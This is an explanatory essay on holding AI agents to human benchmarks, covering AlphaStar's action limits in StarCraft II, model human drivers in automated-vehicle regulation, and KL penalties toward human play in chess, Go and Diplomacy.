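In the ten games it won, AlphaStar also saw more of the map at once than a human player, who sees one part at a time and must move the camera to look elsewhere. It received data on every visible unit without moving a camera, and in some battles it controlled groups in several places at once. DeepMind replied that its agents switched their attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did. DeepMind then trained a version that had to use a camera, and it did almost as well as the original in internal ratings.

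MaNa beat the camera version of AlphaStar in the live game, but that result is weak evidence about the camera's effect because, as Korzekwa points out, this agent had trained for only half as long as the ones MaNa had lost to. The agents that played TLO had trained for the same shorter time, and in DeepMind's internal games they lost 94% of the time to the agents that later beat MaNa.

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar's reaction delay averaged 350 milliseconds, compared with 230 milliseconds for the fighting-game agent. But much of AlphaStar's delay came from its choice of when to look at the game next. It could respond quickly to something that happened just before a planned look, but it missed anything that happened just after one until the next look. An agent can learn to look more often when a battle is near, so it can react quickly then even if its average delay is long.

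### A conjecture about needless clicks

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarised an outside critic's explanation for the generous cap. According to this account, AlphaStar learned pointless clicking from the human games it had imitated. Under a strict cap, these clicks would have used up its allowance and held back its learning, so DeepMind had to raise the limit. AlphaStar could then use the whole of the larger allowance for useful actions in battle.

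This conjecture about DeepMind's reasons has some support. Vinyals agreed that the agents repeated movement orders and flickered the camera early in the game, and thought that imitation might be the cause. But he also said that the limits came from human statistics, which could explain a loose cap on their own, because the people in the statistics made pointless clicks too. Participants in the online debate also pointed out that DeepMind could have dealt with the problem in other ways, such as filtering useless clicks out of the replays or giving the agent a small penalty for each click.

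Others doubted that the speed was a flaw. In the LessWrong discussion of Korzekwa's article, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, one commenter conceded that the fight was unfair but said that AlphaStar was using the same skills that separate professionals from amateurs. An agent that makes 40 good decisions in five seconds has to choose the right ones. Speed alone is not enough to win, since earlier StarCraft programs acted far faster than AlphaStar and still lost to strong amateurs.

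Korzekwa would answer that everyone already knew computers were fast, and that the interesting question is whether they can make better decisions than people. Watching a burst at 500 actions per minute (APM) cannot settle this, because viewers see the agent's choice of each action and its execution together. If the agent plays at a speed people can match and still wins, its decisions must account for more of the result. DeepMind's next version of AlphaStar came closer to testing this.

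### The October 2019 rules

In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder, the game's online ranking system, against players who had opted in. Players soon shared replays of opponents they suspected of being AlphaStar. In the replays Korzekwa examined, these opponents reached at most 380 actions per minute (APM), and their peaks came outside combat.

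The tighter limits brought AlphaStar's speed into the human range, but they did not affect the other habits by which people recognised it. It never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that skilled players rely on to select their units. It sometimes trapped itself in its own base behind its buildings, or kept to a plan that was plainly failing.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, October 2019) set out the new rules for AlphaStar. The agent could execute at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, and a monitoring layer between the agent and the game enforced the limit. AlphaStar also had to play through a camera. It saw less detail about units outside the camera's view and could take certain actions, such as placing buildings, only within it.

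A footnote to DeepMind's October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), defines one agent action as selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game's counter may record as up to three actions. Moving the camera also uses one of the 22 actions allowed every five seconds, although the game doesn't count it. The cap is therefore 264 agent actions a minute, or up to 792 APM on the game's counter.

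January's limits also applied to the agent's own actions, so the two sets of limits can be roughly compared. AlphaStar's maximum over five seconds fell from 50 actions to 22. Its maximum over a minute fell only from 300 to 264, because the new rule set a limit only for five-second windows. The change therefore mostly tightened the limit on short bursts, which had caused the complaints. Duplicate actions no longer counted, so pointless repetition would not have used up the allowance, whatever role it had played in January.

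An AlphaStar action is hard to equate with a human action. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which describes later agents trained entirely on recorded games, notes that players can press a key so quickly that the game receives more than one identical order in a single time step. Those agents therefore had a separate "repeat" setting that let one action stand for several key presses.

The October version took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation. The wait it had chosen before that observation was additional, averaging 370 milliseconds and sometimes lasting several seconds.

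Vinyals and colleagues accept that nobody agrees on what is fair in a real-time match between a person and a computer. They drew up the conditions with professional players and Blizzard employees, and TLO approved them. He found AlphaStar's control excellent and precise, but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. TLO was a co-author of the paper, so he was hardly an independent judge, but he had lost to the January version and was well placed to compare the two. DeepMind based the January limits on statistics about human speed, and the October limits partly on what experts felt to be fair.

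The paper also compares AlphaStar's effective actions per minute with those of its human opponents on the ladder. The middle column gives the rate that each side exceeded in only one of every thousand measurements.

| Race (AlphaStar / humans) | Average | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 / 174 | 487 / 671 | 571 / 873 |
| Protoss | 187 / 165 | 503 / 739 | 587 / 1,814 |
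| Zerg | 211 / 205 | 655 / 1,259 | 823 / 4,166 |

AlphaStar averaged slightly more actions per minute than its opponents, but its peaks were much lower. This is a stronger claim than the one DeepMind made in January because the October figures count effective actions. The human peaks are still a poor measure of speed in combat. A player can send over 100 orders a second by holding down a key, so a peak of 4,166 actions per minute does not represent that many separate decisions. Korzekwa had also found that the highest human rates came mostly from work outside combat, which the October figures do not separate from fighting. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against an advantage in overall speed than against one in combat.

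Under these limits AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server and reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three races. It could therefore play at a very high level without the speed it had in January. It is less clear whether it could still have beaten MaNa. From results players had pieced together by September, Korzekwa estimated that AlphaStar was winning most of its games against Grandmasters but would not have been the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

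### Changing the limit

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different limits and rated them against a fixed set of other agents. A program that never acts has a rating of zero on this scale, and the game's built-in "elite" opponent has 603.

| Limit, relative to AlphaStar's | Actions in five seconds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
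| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | – | 1,392 |

Halving AlphaStar's action limit made almost no difference. Even at a quarter of the normal limit, about 66 actions a minute, the agent was far stronger than the built-in opponent. This counts against the idea that a strict cap would have severely impaired AlphaStar's learning, at least for the October version, which differed from January's in several ways.

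Surprisingly, an agent with no action limit was weaker than one with AlphaStar's limit, and the gap implies that it would lose about six in ten games between them. An ideal optimiser could never do worse with a looser cap, because it could always choose to stay within the stricter one, so the explanation must lie in how the agents learn. The paper suggests that the faster agents may have spent their training refining their control of individual units instead of exploring a variety of strategies.

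These experiments used one map, one race and much less training than the final system received. With more training, the unlimited agents might have caught up. The agents also played against other programs, so the ratings do not measure how much extra speed would help against people.

### How human data shaped the agent

Besides the action limit, AlphaStar was constrained by its training on human games. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained it by behavioural cloning on 971,000 replays from players in the top 22% of the ranking. It then fine-tuned this policy on 16,000 winning games by players with far higher ratings. The imitation policy alone ranked above 84% of human players. The human behaviour it learned to match was therefore a mixture of play from both groups.

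When the researchers had the imitation policy play against itself under various action limits, AlphaStar's limit of 22 actions in five seconds did not affect the policy's performance. The policy copied people and seldom needed more actions than that, so the cap mattered mainly once the agent began training to win.

During that second stage, the KL penalty described earlier reduced AlphaStar's reward whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. DeepMind used the penalty mainly to help the agent learn. Many StarCraft strategies work only when a player completes every step. Choi gives the example of the Banshee, an aircraft that can turn invisible. To use it well, a player has to scout the enemy, put up a series of buildings, research the invisibility and then hide and reveal the aircraft at the right moments. Skipping any step makes the plan worse than not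 trying it, so an agent that experiments at random will almost never find it, while one that stays close to human play will keep trying it.

A penalty for straying from the average player could still leave the agent with one favourite plan. The researchers therefore summarised each human game in a statistic called z, which recorded the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared over the whole game. In some training games, the agent received a z drawn at random from the human data and earned extra reward for following it. This links choices made many minutes apart, which is hard to do with a penalty on single actions. The agent can then follow one person's plan for a whole game, unlike the cloned driver who brakes early at one junction and late at the next.

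This variety came from training, but in its ranked games AlphaStar played without a z and chose its own strategy. Diego Schwimer, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, said it had the reflexes and speed of the best professionals but a style "entirely its own".

The researchers measured how much each use of human data contributed, on the same scale as before. An agent that learned with no human data reached a rating of 149, below even the game's "very easy" opponent at 418. The imitation policy without any reinforcement learning reached 936. Starting reinforcement learning from that policy raised the rating only to 1,020. Adding the KL penalty raised it to 1,400, and then adding z raised it to 1,540. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning appeared only when the agent also had to stay near human play. In the invented game, a penalty always reduces the agent's reward, but in StarCraft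 II it helped the agent win because a real agent must first discover how to play well.

The penalty may also have covered some gaps in the hard limits. AlphaStar could still select any set of units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than a person can with control groups, and it could aim more accurately than people can outside the camera's view. Vinyals and colleagues observe that the agent does not seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit its training on human data. Their evidence is mainly TLO's impression of how it played. If they are right, the agent kept to human habits even where no rule required it. Longer training or a weaker penalty might have changed that, so the penalty is a less dependable safeguard than the cap.

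### Delay, noise and fatigue

OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, together called OpenAI Five, had a 200-millisecond reaction time. This delays every response but does not limit the number of actions, so an agent that can predict the next fifth of a second can still send a steady stream of exact orders. OpenAI Five also played without a camera limit, and its agents shared everything they observed, as Choi notes. Human teammates have to talk to share what they see, so OpenAI Five could coordinate unrealistically well even though each agent's reaction time was realistic.

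A longer delay would limit AlphaStar more. One participant in the debate over AlphaStar suggested replacing all the separate limits with a delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds. Units would move before an order took effect, so precise control would become much less valuable and planning ahead more valuable. But the delay would be longer than a real person's, so the agent would match people at one skill by being worse than them at simple reactions.

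In 2013, Fujii and colleagues proposed a broader set of limits. *Towards Human-Like RL* describes them as biological constraints, such as sensory error, delays in perceiving and moving, and physical fatigue, and treats an APM limit as an example of the same idea. With sensory error, the agent aims at a slightly wrong position, so its accuracy varies from one action to the next. With fatigue, its abilities at any moment depend on how hard it has been working. AlphaStar's cap did not include sensory error, which is one reason its fast actions could be so exact.

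January's four windows roughly resembled fatigue, because they let the agent sustain 600 APM for a few seconds but only 300 for a minute. However, the agent got its full speed back as soon as old actions dropped out of the window, and the limits were the same in its first game as in its tenth. October's single window didn't have even this feature, since an agent could play at its maximum rate for an entire game. A designer who wanted a cap to reflect human fatigue would have to measure how quickly players slow down and how much they differ, which takes far more human data than choosing one number.

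## The model human driver in rules for automated driving

AlphaStar's action limits kept a fast program within human speed, whereas rules for automated cars use human reactions as a minimum. The car must brake in time whenever a careful person could have. Fixed thresholds are most useful here because an inspector can check whether a car met the standard without knowing anything about its software.

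### Which collisions count as preventable

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h. While the system is active, it must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

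An annex gives a method for calculating whether a collision is "preventable". The method simulates a competent and careful human driver in three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and exposes an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, it counts as preventable and the automated car must avoid it too.

The annex offers two model drivers as guidance. These are their settings for a cut-in on a dry road.

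| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to react when | the other car's centre is over 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | the other car moves toward the driver's lane and the gap is too short |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | none |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Time to reach hardest braking | 0.6 s | about 0.5 s |

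The first driver either brakes fully or does nothing. The second brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 metres per second squared when the gap is too short for comfort and harder when a crash is imminent. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a web page that tracks changes to the regulation, lists four later supplements up to 2025, and its summaries mention no change to these figures.

### A cut-in with numbers

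Suppose an automated car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second. A car doing 20 metres per second starts to move over from the next lane at one metre per second. The gap between them closes at 10 metres per second.

The first model driver starts to react once the slower car is 0.375 metres off centre. The driver takes 1.15 seconds to judge the risk and get to the brake, and the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres in that time. The brakes take another 0.6 seconds to reach full force, during which the gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres. The closing speed is then 7.7 metres per second, and full braking reduces it to zero over another 3.9 metres.

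The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres. If the gap was 22 metres, the collision was preventable, and an automated car that hit the other vehicle has breached the standard. If it was 18 metres, the model driver also crashes, at a closing speed of about 24 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable. The model driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, but here that is already true by the time the driver is ready to brake.

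The second model driver has weaker brakes but starts braking about 0.8 seconds earlier, because it reacts as soon as the other car moves sideways, without first judging the risk. The first driver needs nearly 25 metres from the start of that movement, and the second needs less than 22. More of these collisions are therefore classed as preventable under the second model.

The main text of the regulation has its own formula for cut-ins, equivalent to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. It measures the gap later, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. With lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide, the formula gives 19.6 metres on the scale used for the first driver, which is slightly stricter than that driver's 21. If the other car drifted across at half the speed, the formula would give about 27 metres and the model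 driver would be stricter. The exact minimum therefore depends on which paragraph an inspector applies, but both give a definite answer.

### What an inspector can check

Anyone who knows the two speeds, the gap and the other car's sideways movement can repeat this calculation. An inspector can run the same cut-in on a test track or in simulation, and software for the second model driver is openly available. Checking a KL budget would be much harder, because the inspector would need both the agent's and the anchor policy's probabilities for every action in every situation, and some reason to trust the anchor.

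A minimum standard for crash rates is also harder to check than one for single situations. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), EU regulation 2022/1426 sets a target for accidents per hour, and it is difficult to prove that a system meets such a target in all the conditions it is built for. Serious accidents are rare, so evidence accumulates slowly, whereas a cut-in test gives a result the same day.

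*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) notes that the regulation assumes particular ways of describing its three situations without further consideration. The example above simplifies the lane change by having the other car move sideways at a constant speed, but a real driver might hesitate, swerve back or brake.

The models' values are also hard to check. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, point out that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the first model's values, although a separate Japanese industry document gives some background. They found no earlier study that had tested either model on real crashes or near-crashes, so they did so themselves.

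### Testing the model drivers against people

Their data came from a study in which more than 3,000 American volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. From it they took 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time to avoid a collision. They reconstructed each one from the video, removed the volunteer's braking, and let each model driver respond instead.

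The first model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second braked substantially earlier than the volunteers, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. That explanation fits the settings in the table, where the second model has no 0.375-metre allowance for a car that is only wandering in its lane. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the first model was less competent than it was supposed to be and the second was overly careful.

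A model that brakes late sets the minimum too low, because it classes some collisions that real drivers avoided as unpreventable. The size of the error is uncertain because the sample contained only near-crashes. Every volunteer in it had avoided a collision, and a fair sample of careful drivers might include a few who would have crashed. The sample also left out drivers who steered away, because neither model can steer. But the researchers had excluded events in which distraction played a part, so they compared the models with roughly the right drivers.

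### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, tests its cars against a reference driver called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company simulates dangerous situations started by another road user and compares its system with NIEON on collisions and on collisions that cause injury. Waymo combines this test with others to judge whether its system is ready.

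NIEON's response times follow a statistical distribution fitted to those of human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. Response time rises linearly with the "ramp-up time", which is roughly how long a situation takes to go from normal to plainly dangerous. The model therefore responds faster to a car that swerves in suddenly than to one that drifts across. This helps with the lack of a clear starting point for timing reactions in real traffic, whereas UN Regulation No. 157 starts timing once the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways.

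Changing the line's intercept makes every response faster or slower by the same amount. The paper compares this to choosing a different percentile of the human population. In the cut-in above, a driver who responded 0.2 seconds sooner would need two metres less, so Waymo's choice of intercept determines which collisions its system has to avoid.

If a company picks its own reference driver, outsiders are likely to ask how it chose, and they may find the model harder to use than the UN's. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a newer model of how people avoid crashes. Four of its authors were employed by Waymo, and it states that patent applications may cover some of its techniques.

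Waymo's results on public roads compare its vehicles with ordinary traffic, including drunk and distracted drivers. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites the company's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, using data from Waymo, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. The differences are large, but they do not establish how often an attentive driver would have crashed over the same miles.

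### Attentive, average and actual drivers

A small change to the cut-in example shows how much the choice of reference driver matters. Suppose nine in ten drivers react as quickly as the first model driver, while the tenth is looking at a phone and reacts a second later. The attentive drivers need a gap of 21 metres, and the distracted one needs 31.

Now suppose the gap is 25 metres. The attentive drivers all stop in time and the distracted one crashes, so the population crashes in 10% of these cut-ins. An automated car that crashed in 5% of them would crash half as often as the population, but it would still fail a standard based on the attentive driver, who never crashes at that distance.

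"As safe as the average driver" could refer here to the average reaction time or the average outcome. The average reaction time of the ten drivers is 1.25 seconds, and a driver with that reaction time needs 22 metres, so also never crashes at 25. The automated car would therefore fail a standard based on the average reaction time but pass one based on the average outcome. Averaging the reaction times hides the few drivers who cause most of the harm.

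At a gap of 19 metres everyone crashes, and none of these standards requires the automated car to do better. A standard based on an attentive driver is therefore demanding mainly where human inattention causes the crash, and much less so where no human could avoid one.

Before their joint report of 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted the public on three possible safety standards for automated vehicles. A vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to *Automated vehicles*, all respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The Scottish Law Commission records the view that all three standards were too low. The commissions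 left the choice to ministers.

### "Careful and competent" in British law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and at improving road safety overall. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026. Consultation closed on 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, reports that the final version should go to Parliament for approval next year.

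The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. The government argues that this is already well above the average, which includes drivers who are impaired, distracted, or skilled but careless. It also says that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that such a standard might delay vehicles that would save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard unambitious given what the technology can do. Their objection has some force where a machine could react fast enough to prevent a crash that no person could prevent.

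The draft sets out ten principles but no numerical standards. The government considered targets such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to that of the safest few per cent of them. It rejected such targets because trials in Britain will be too small to give statistically significant results for some time, and because collision figures become available only after the vehicles are on the road. These objections apply to crash-rate targets, but not to a calculation like the UN's, which an inspector can carry out before approval.

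Officials will assess behaviour, such as whether a vehicle anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. For this purpose, two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach and defines its reference driver as someone skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Examiners can judge much more than a formula covers, but two examiners may disagree, and a company whose vehicle fails can more easily dispute the result.

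The wording is also open to dispute, although it is familiar in law. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes it as the benchmark already used for human drivers. But Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues found in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* that earlier consultation had shown it was not clearly defined. Participants in their workshops often found the phrase ambiguous, and accepted it more readily once they knew it meant better than average.

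One of the draft principles describes the reference human fairly precisely. Any human data used for comparison should represent unimpaired, undistracted British drivers who are obeying the traffic rules, in comparable places and circumstances. A company could not use that description to justify comparing its cars with all American drivers.

International rules are moving in the same direction. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a broader regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation also uses the competent and careful driver as its general standard, but manufacturers have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Under the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS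 guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer should explain how it has determined and applied the standard. It may use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, and neither approach is presumed better.

This makes sense for vehicles that will drive in cities, where three motorway situations would cover very little. The drawback for inspectors is that two manufacturers may now pass with different reference drivers. The new regulation partly makes up for this with checks after approval. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must monitor how their vehicles perform on the road, and that vehicles must record safety-relevant data for oversight.

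### A minimum for cars and a maximum for game agents

The model driver sets a minimum standard that a manufacturer may exceed by any amount, whereas the cap on AlphaStar in StarCraft II set a maximum. A reaction time of a twentieth of a second would give a car an unfair advantage in a contest against people, but it is welcome on the road. Under the annex to UN Regulation No. 157, automated systems are expected to avoid some collisions that a human could not.

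A minimum therefore does nothing to make a car human-like. The driver behind an automated car still has human reactions. By the first model's figures, a person following at 108 km/h needs to be about 1.9 seconds behind to stop safely if the car ahead suddenly brakes at 1 g, so someone only one second behind would hit it. An automated car could pass every cut-in test by braking very hard and early, yet endanger the people following it.

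Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and lack a comprehensive way to assess driving. A car could meet the UN's collision standard and still hesitate at every gap in traffic or wander within its lane, although other clauses address some of this.

Regulators can set numerical limits for some kinds of courtesy. UN Regulation No. 157 requires an automated car changing lanes to aim not to make an approaching car brake. If traffic makes some braking necessary, the other car must not have to decelerate at more than 3 metres per second squared, unless national rules are more specific. This limit is a cap, like AlphaStar's, and an inspector can check it, but deciding whether the braking was necessary takes judgement. The regulation also requires lane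 changes to be predictable for other vehicles but gives no number for predictability. The British draft likewise describes predictability and consideration in words.

Raising the minimum can make driving less human. Cars tuned to match the second model driver might brake whenever a car in the next lane drifted slightly, which the American volunteers did not do. One respondent in Britain warned that people might drive more aggressively around automated vehicles they found too cautious. To make a car drive in a way that others recognise, its designers need a record of ordinary driving, most of which never comes near a collision threshold.

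## Penalties toward human play in Diplomacy, chess and Go

Designers of game-playing agents have plenty of records of how people ordinarily play, because websites store the games played on them. Jacob and colleagues used such records to build agents that play well and play like people, whereas the usual methods achieved only one or the other.

Behavioural cloning predicts human moves well, but the resulting policy, or clone, plays worse than the strong players it copies. For chess, Jacob and colleagues used existing clones called Maia, which learned from Lichess games. The clone trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in the fastest games, where people also have little time to plan. In Go, clones of top experts and masters had reached only the middle of the expert range on online servers.

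Self-play produces much stronger agents that play less like people. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by reinforcement learning, with strengths from upper amateur to superhuman. The three versions predicted about 35%, 43% and 43% of human moves, compared with 57.8% for a model trained to imitate human play. People find it hard to learn from moves they would never consider. In cooperative tasks, the mismatch can be dangerous. For example, a self-driving car at a four-way stop has to follow the local convention even if self-play has found another one that works equally well.

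### Searching ahead from a human anchor

A clone picks its move without looking ahead, but strong players work out what might follow. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the agent search ahead while keeping the clone as its anchor policy. Later papers call this method piKL.

For chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, the standard method in programs such as AlphaZero. The program explores one line of play at a time. At each position along the line, it follows the move with the highest value of

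Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (N(a) + 1),

where Q(a) is the average result the search has found so far after move a, τ(a) is the clone's probability for that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all moves together. When a line reaches a new position, the clone's network, which learned to predict results as well as moves, estimates the likely result, and the program updates its averages. The second term favours moves that people often play, and it shrinks as the search tries them. At the end, the program plays each move in proportion to how often the search tried it.

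The constant c sets the weight given to the human record. Grill and colleagues showed that this procedure approximates the best policy under a forward-KL penalty. Jacob and colleagues explored 50 lines per move, which makes the penalty weight λ about one seventh of c. The table gives their results for the strongest chess clone and for a Go clone trained on professional games. Accuracy is the share of positions in which the agent's first choice matched the human's move. Win rates are against the clone alone.

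| c | λ | Chess accuracy | Chess win rate | Go accuracy | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.4 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

For most values of c, the agent became both stronger and better at predicting people. In the invented game, the designer knew the human distribution exactly, so every step away from it made the agent less human-like. A clone only approximates that distribution, and because human players also look ahead, a little search corrects a mistake in the clone. The gains support this explanation. Search improved accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100 but by 1.1 points for those around 1900. For the higher-rated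 group, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about two points in the slowest ones.

Maia's developers had previously found that search made their clones worse at predicting human moves. They had used a standard chess engine's settings, so the benefit of search depends on choosing c well.

Accuracy on the first choice is a poor measure of variation, because an agent that always plays the most popular move scores the same as one that plays it as often as people do. Jacob and colleagues therefore also measured cross-entropy, which is lower when an agent gives higher probabilities to the moves people actually played. Moderate search reduced it from 1.440 to 1.418 in chess and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go. These small improvements suggest that search brought the whole distribution of moves closer to the human one. No people played against these agents, so the claim that a well-tuned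 one could match a player rated 1900 is still an inference.

### Seven players moving at once

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's move, and a player without help is unlikely to win. The researchers used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and can signal intentions only through their orders. A player needs 18 centres to win outright. In a drawn game, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts, so seven equal players average 14.3%.

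Ordinary tree search is unsound when players move simultaneously, because the best orders depend on orders nobody can see yet. Jacob and colleagues instead adapted an algorithm called hedge, which works out policies for all seven players together. On each turn it goes through these steps:

1. The clone proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. Each player draws one set from its current policy.
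3. For each candidate set a, the algorithm updates Q(a), the average score that a would have earned against the sets the other players drew. A network trained on human games estimates these scores.
4. Each player's policy changes to π(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ)], and the algorithm returns to step 2.

The algorithm repeats this 512 times while κ shrinks toward zero. Once κ is negligible, the formula becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the reverse-KL solution from the invented game. Here, though, the rewards depend on the other six players, and the same penalty keeps their predicted orders close to human play. The agent draws its actual orders from its average policy over all rounds.

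To measure strength, the researchers put one piKL agent in games with six clones, then one clone in games with six piKL agents.

| λ | Score of one piKL agent among six clones | Score of one clone among six piKL agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| No penalty | 46.5% | 1.5% |

On 226 human games, the agent with λ = 0.1 predicted players' orders about as accurately as the clone, and it was clearly stronger. At λ = 0.001, it was about 6% more accurate than search without a penalty and also scored higher. A mild penalty probably helps because the agent's opponents here are imitations of people, so the agent benefits from predicting them well. Unlike in chess and Go, no value of λ clearly beat the clone at predicting people.

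The unpenalised search agents also had a hard limit based on human data, because they chose from the same lists of up to 30 human-like sets of orders. They still predicted people's play much less well than the penalised agents did. A list of plausible actions does not stop an agent from always choosing the least popular one on it.

### Why a human starting point is not enough

Without a penalty, an agent that starts self-play from a clone can still move away from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained two agents by self-play. One, called DORA, started from random play, and the other, DNVI, started from a clone. During training, the researchers repeatedly checked how often each agent's most likely orders matched those in about 630 human games. Both agents moved away from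 human play as training went on.

Starting self-play from a clone of human play does not change the reward. All seven players are copies of the same agent, so they can drift together into a new convention without losing reward, because they still understand each other. This drift is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game, where the right kind of self-play leads to a policy that no opponent can beat on average. It matters when players need to cooperate, because many conventions work and people use only a few of them. For example, Bakhtin and colleagues say that an agent that learns to communicate through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but played the seven-player game poorly with anyone except itself.

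The researchers then measured each agent's average score against a varied pool of other programs. DORA scored 13% and DNVI 15%, so the human starting point made little difference. Two versions of their new agent, Diplodocus, scored 28% and 29%. Diplodocus also started from a clone, but a KL penalty kept its search close to human play throughout training. Similarly, in earlier work on StarCraft II, the penalty added far more to AlphaStar's rating than the human starting point did. In Diplomacy, the penalty also had to be present during training. Using the penalised search with the clone's own networks only during play did not improve on unpenalised search.

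More recent work also keeps the penalty on during training. In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues applied one to self-taught driving agents, measuring it in the situations the agent reaches instead of those in the recorded data. Such a penalty pulls an agent toward human behavior only if its anchor is human. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty to train a chess network that plays without search, but its anchor comes from an engine's search. The network is meant to be strong, and its results cannot show whether penalties make play more human.

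### A separate λ for each player

With a single λ, piKL models every player as weighing winning against habit in the same way. If λ is low, the agent plays strongly but predicts that everyone else will play just as strongly. If λ is high, its predictions are more human-like, but so is its own play.

Bakhtin and colleagues developed a method called DiL-piKL, short for "distributional lambda piKL", that separates how the agent plays from how it expects others to play. In each round of the search, every player is randomly assigned a λ of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. Players with high values stay close to the clone of human play, and those with low values mostly pursue the best result. After the search, the agent plays the policy for λ = 0.0001, so it expects the other players to be more human-like, on average, than it is.

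Drawing λ at random also makes the agent predict more mistakes. Suppose people choose a sound order 95% of the time and a poor one 5% of the time, and the poor one lowers the expected score by a hundredth of a win. With λ fixed at 0.001, the search gives the poor order a probability of about two in a million. Averaging over the four values raises that to 1.6%. An agent that prepares only for near-perfect play would miss many chances to benefit from opponents' mistakes.

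This distribution captures differences in how much players give up for habit, which is close to a difference in skill, but not differences in the habits themselves. Every λ pulls toward the same clone, so the search models an aggressive player and a cautious one of equal skill the same way, except where their recent orders lead the clone to make different predictions. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained the clone only on the orders of the top half of rated players, using about 46,000 games from the website webDiplomacy.

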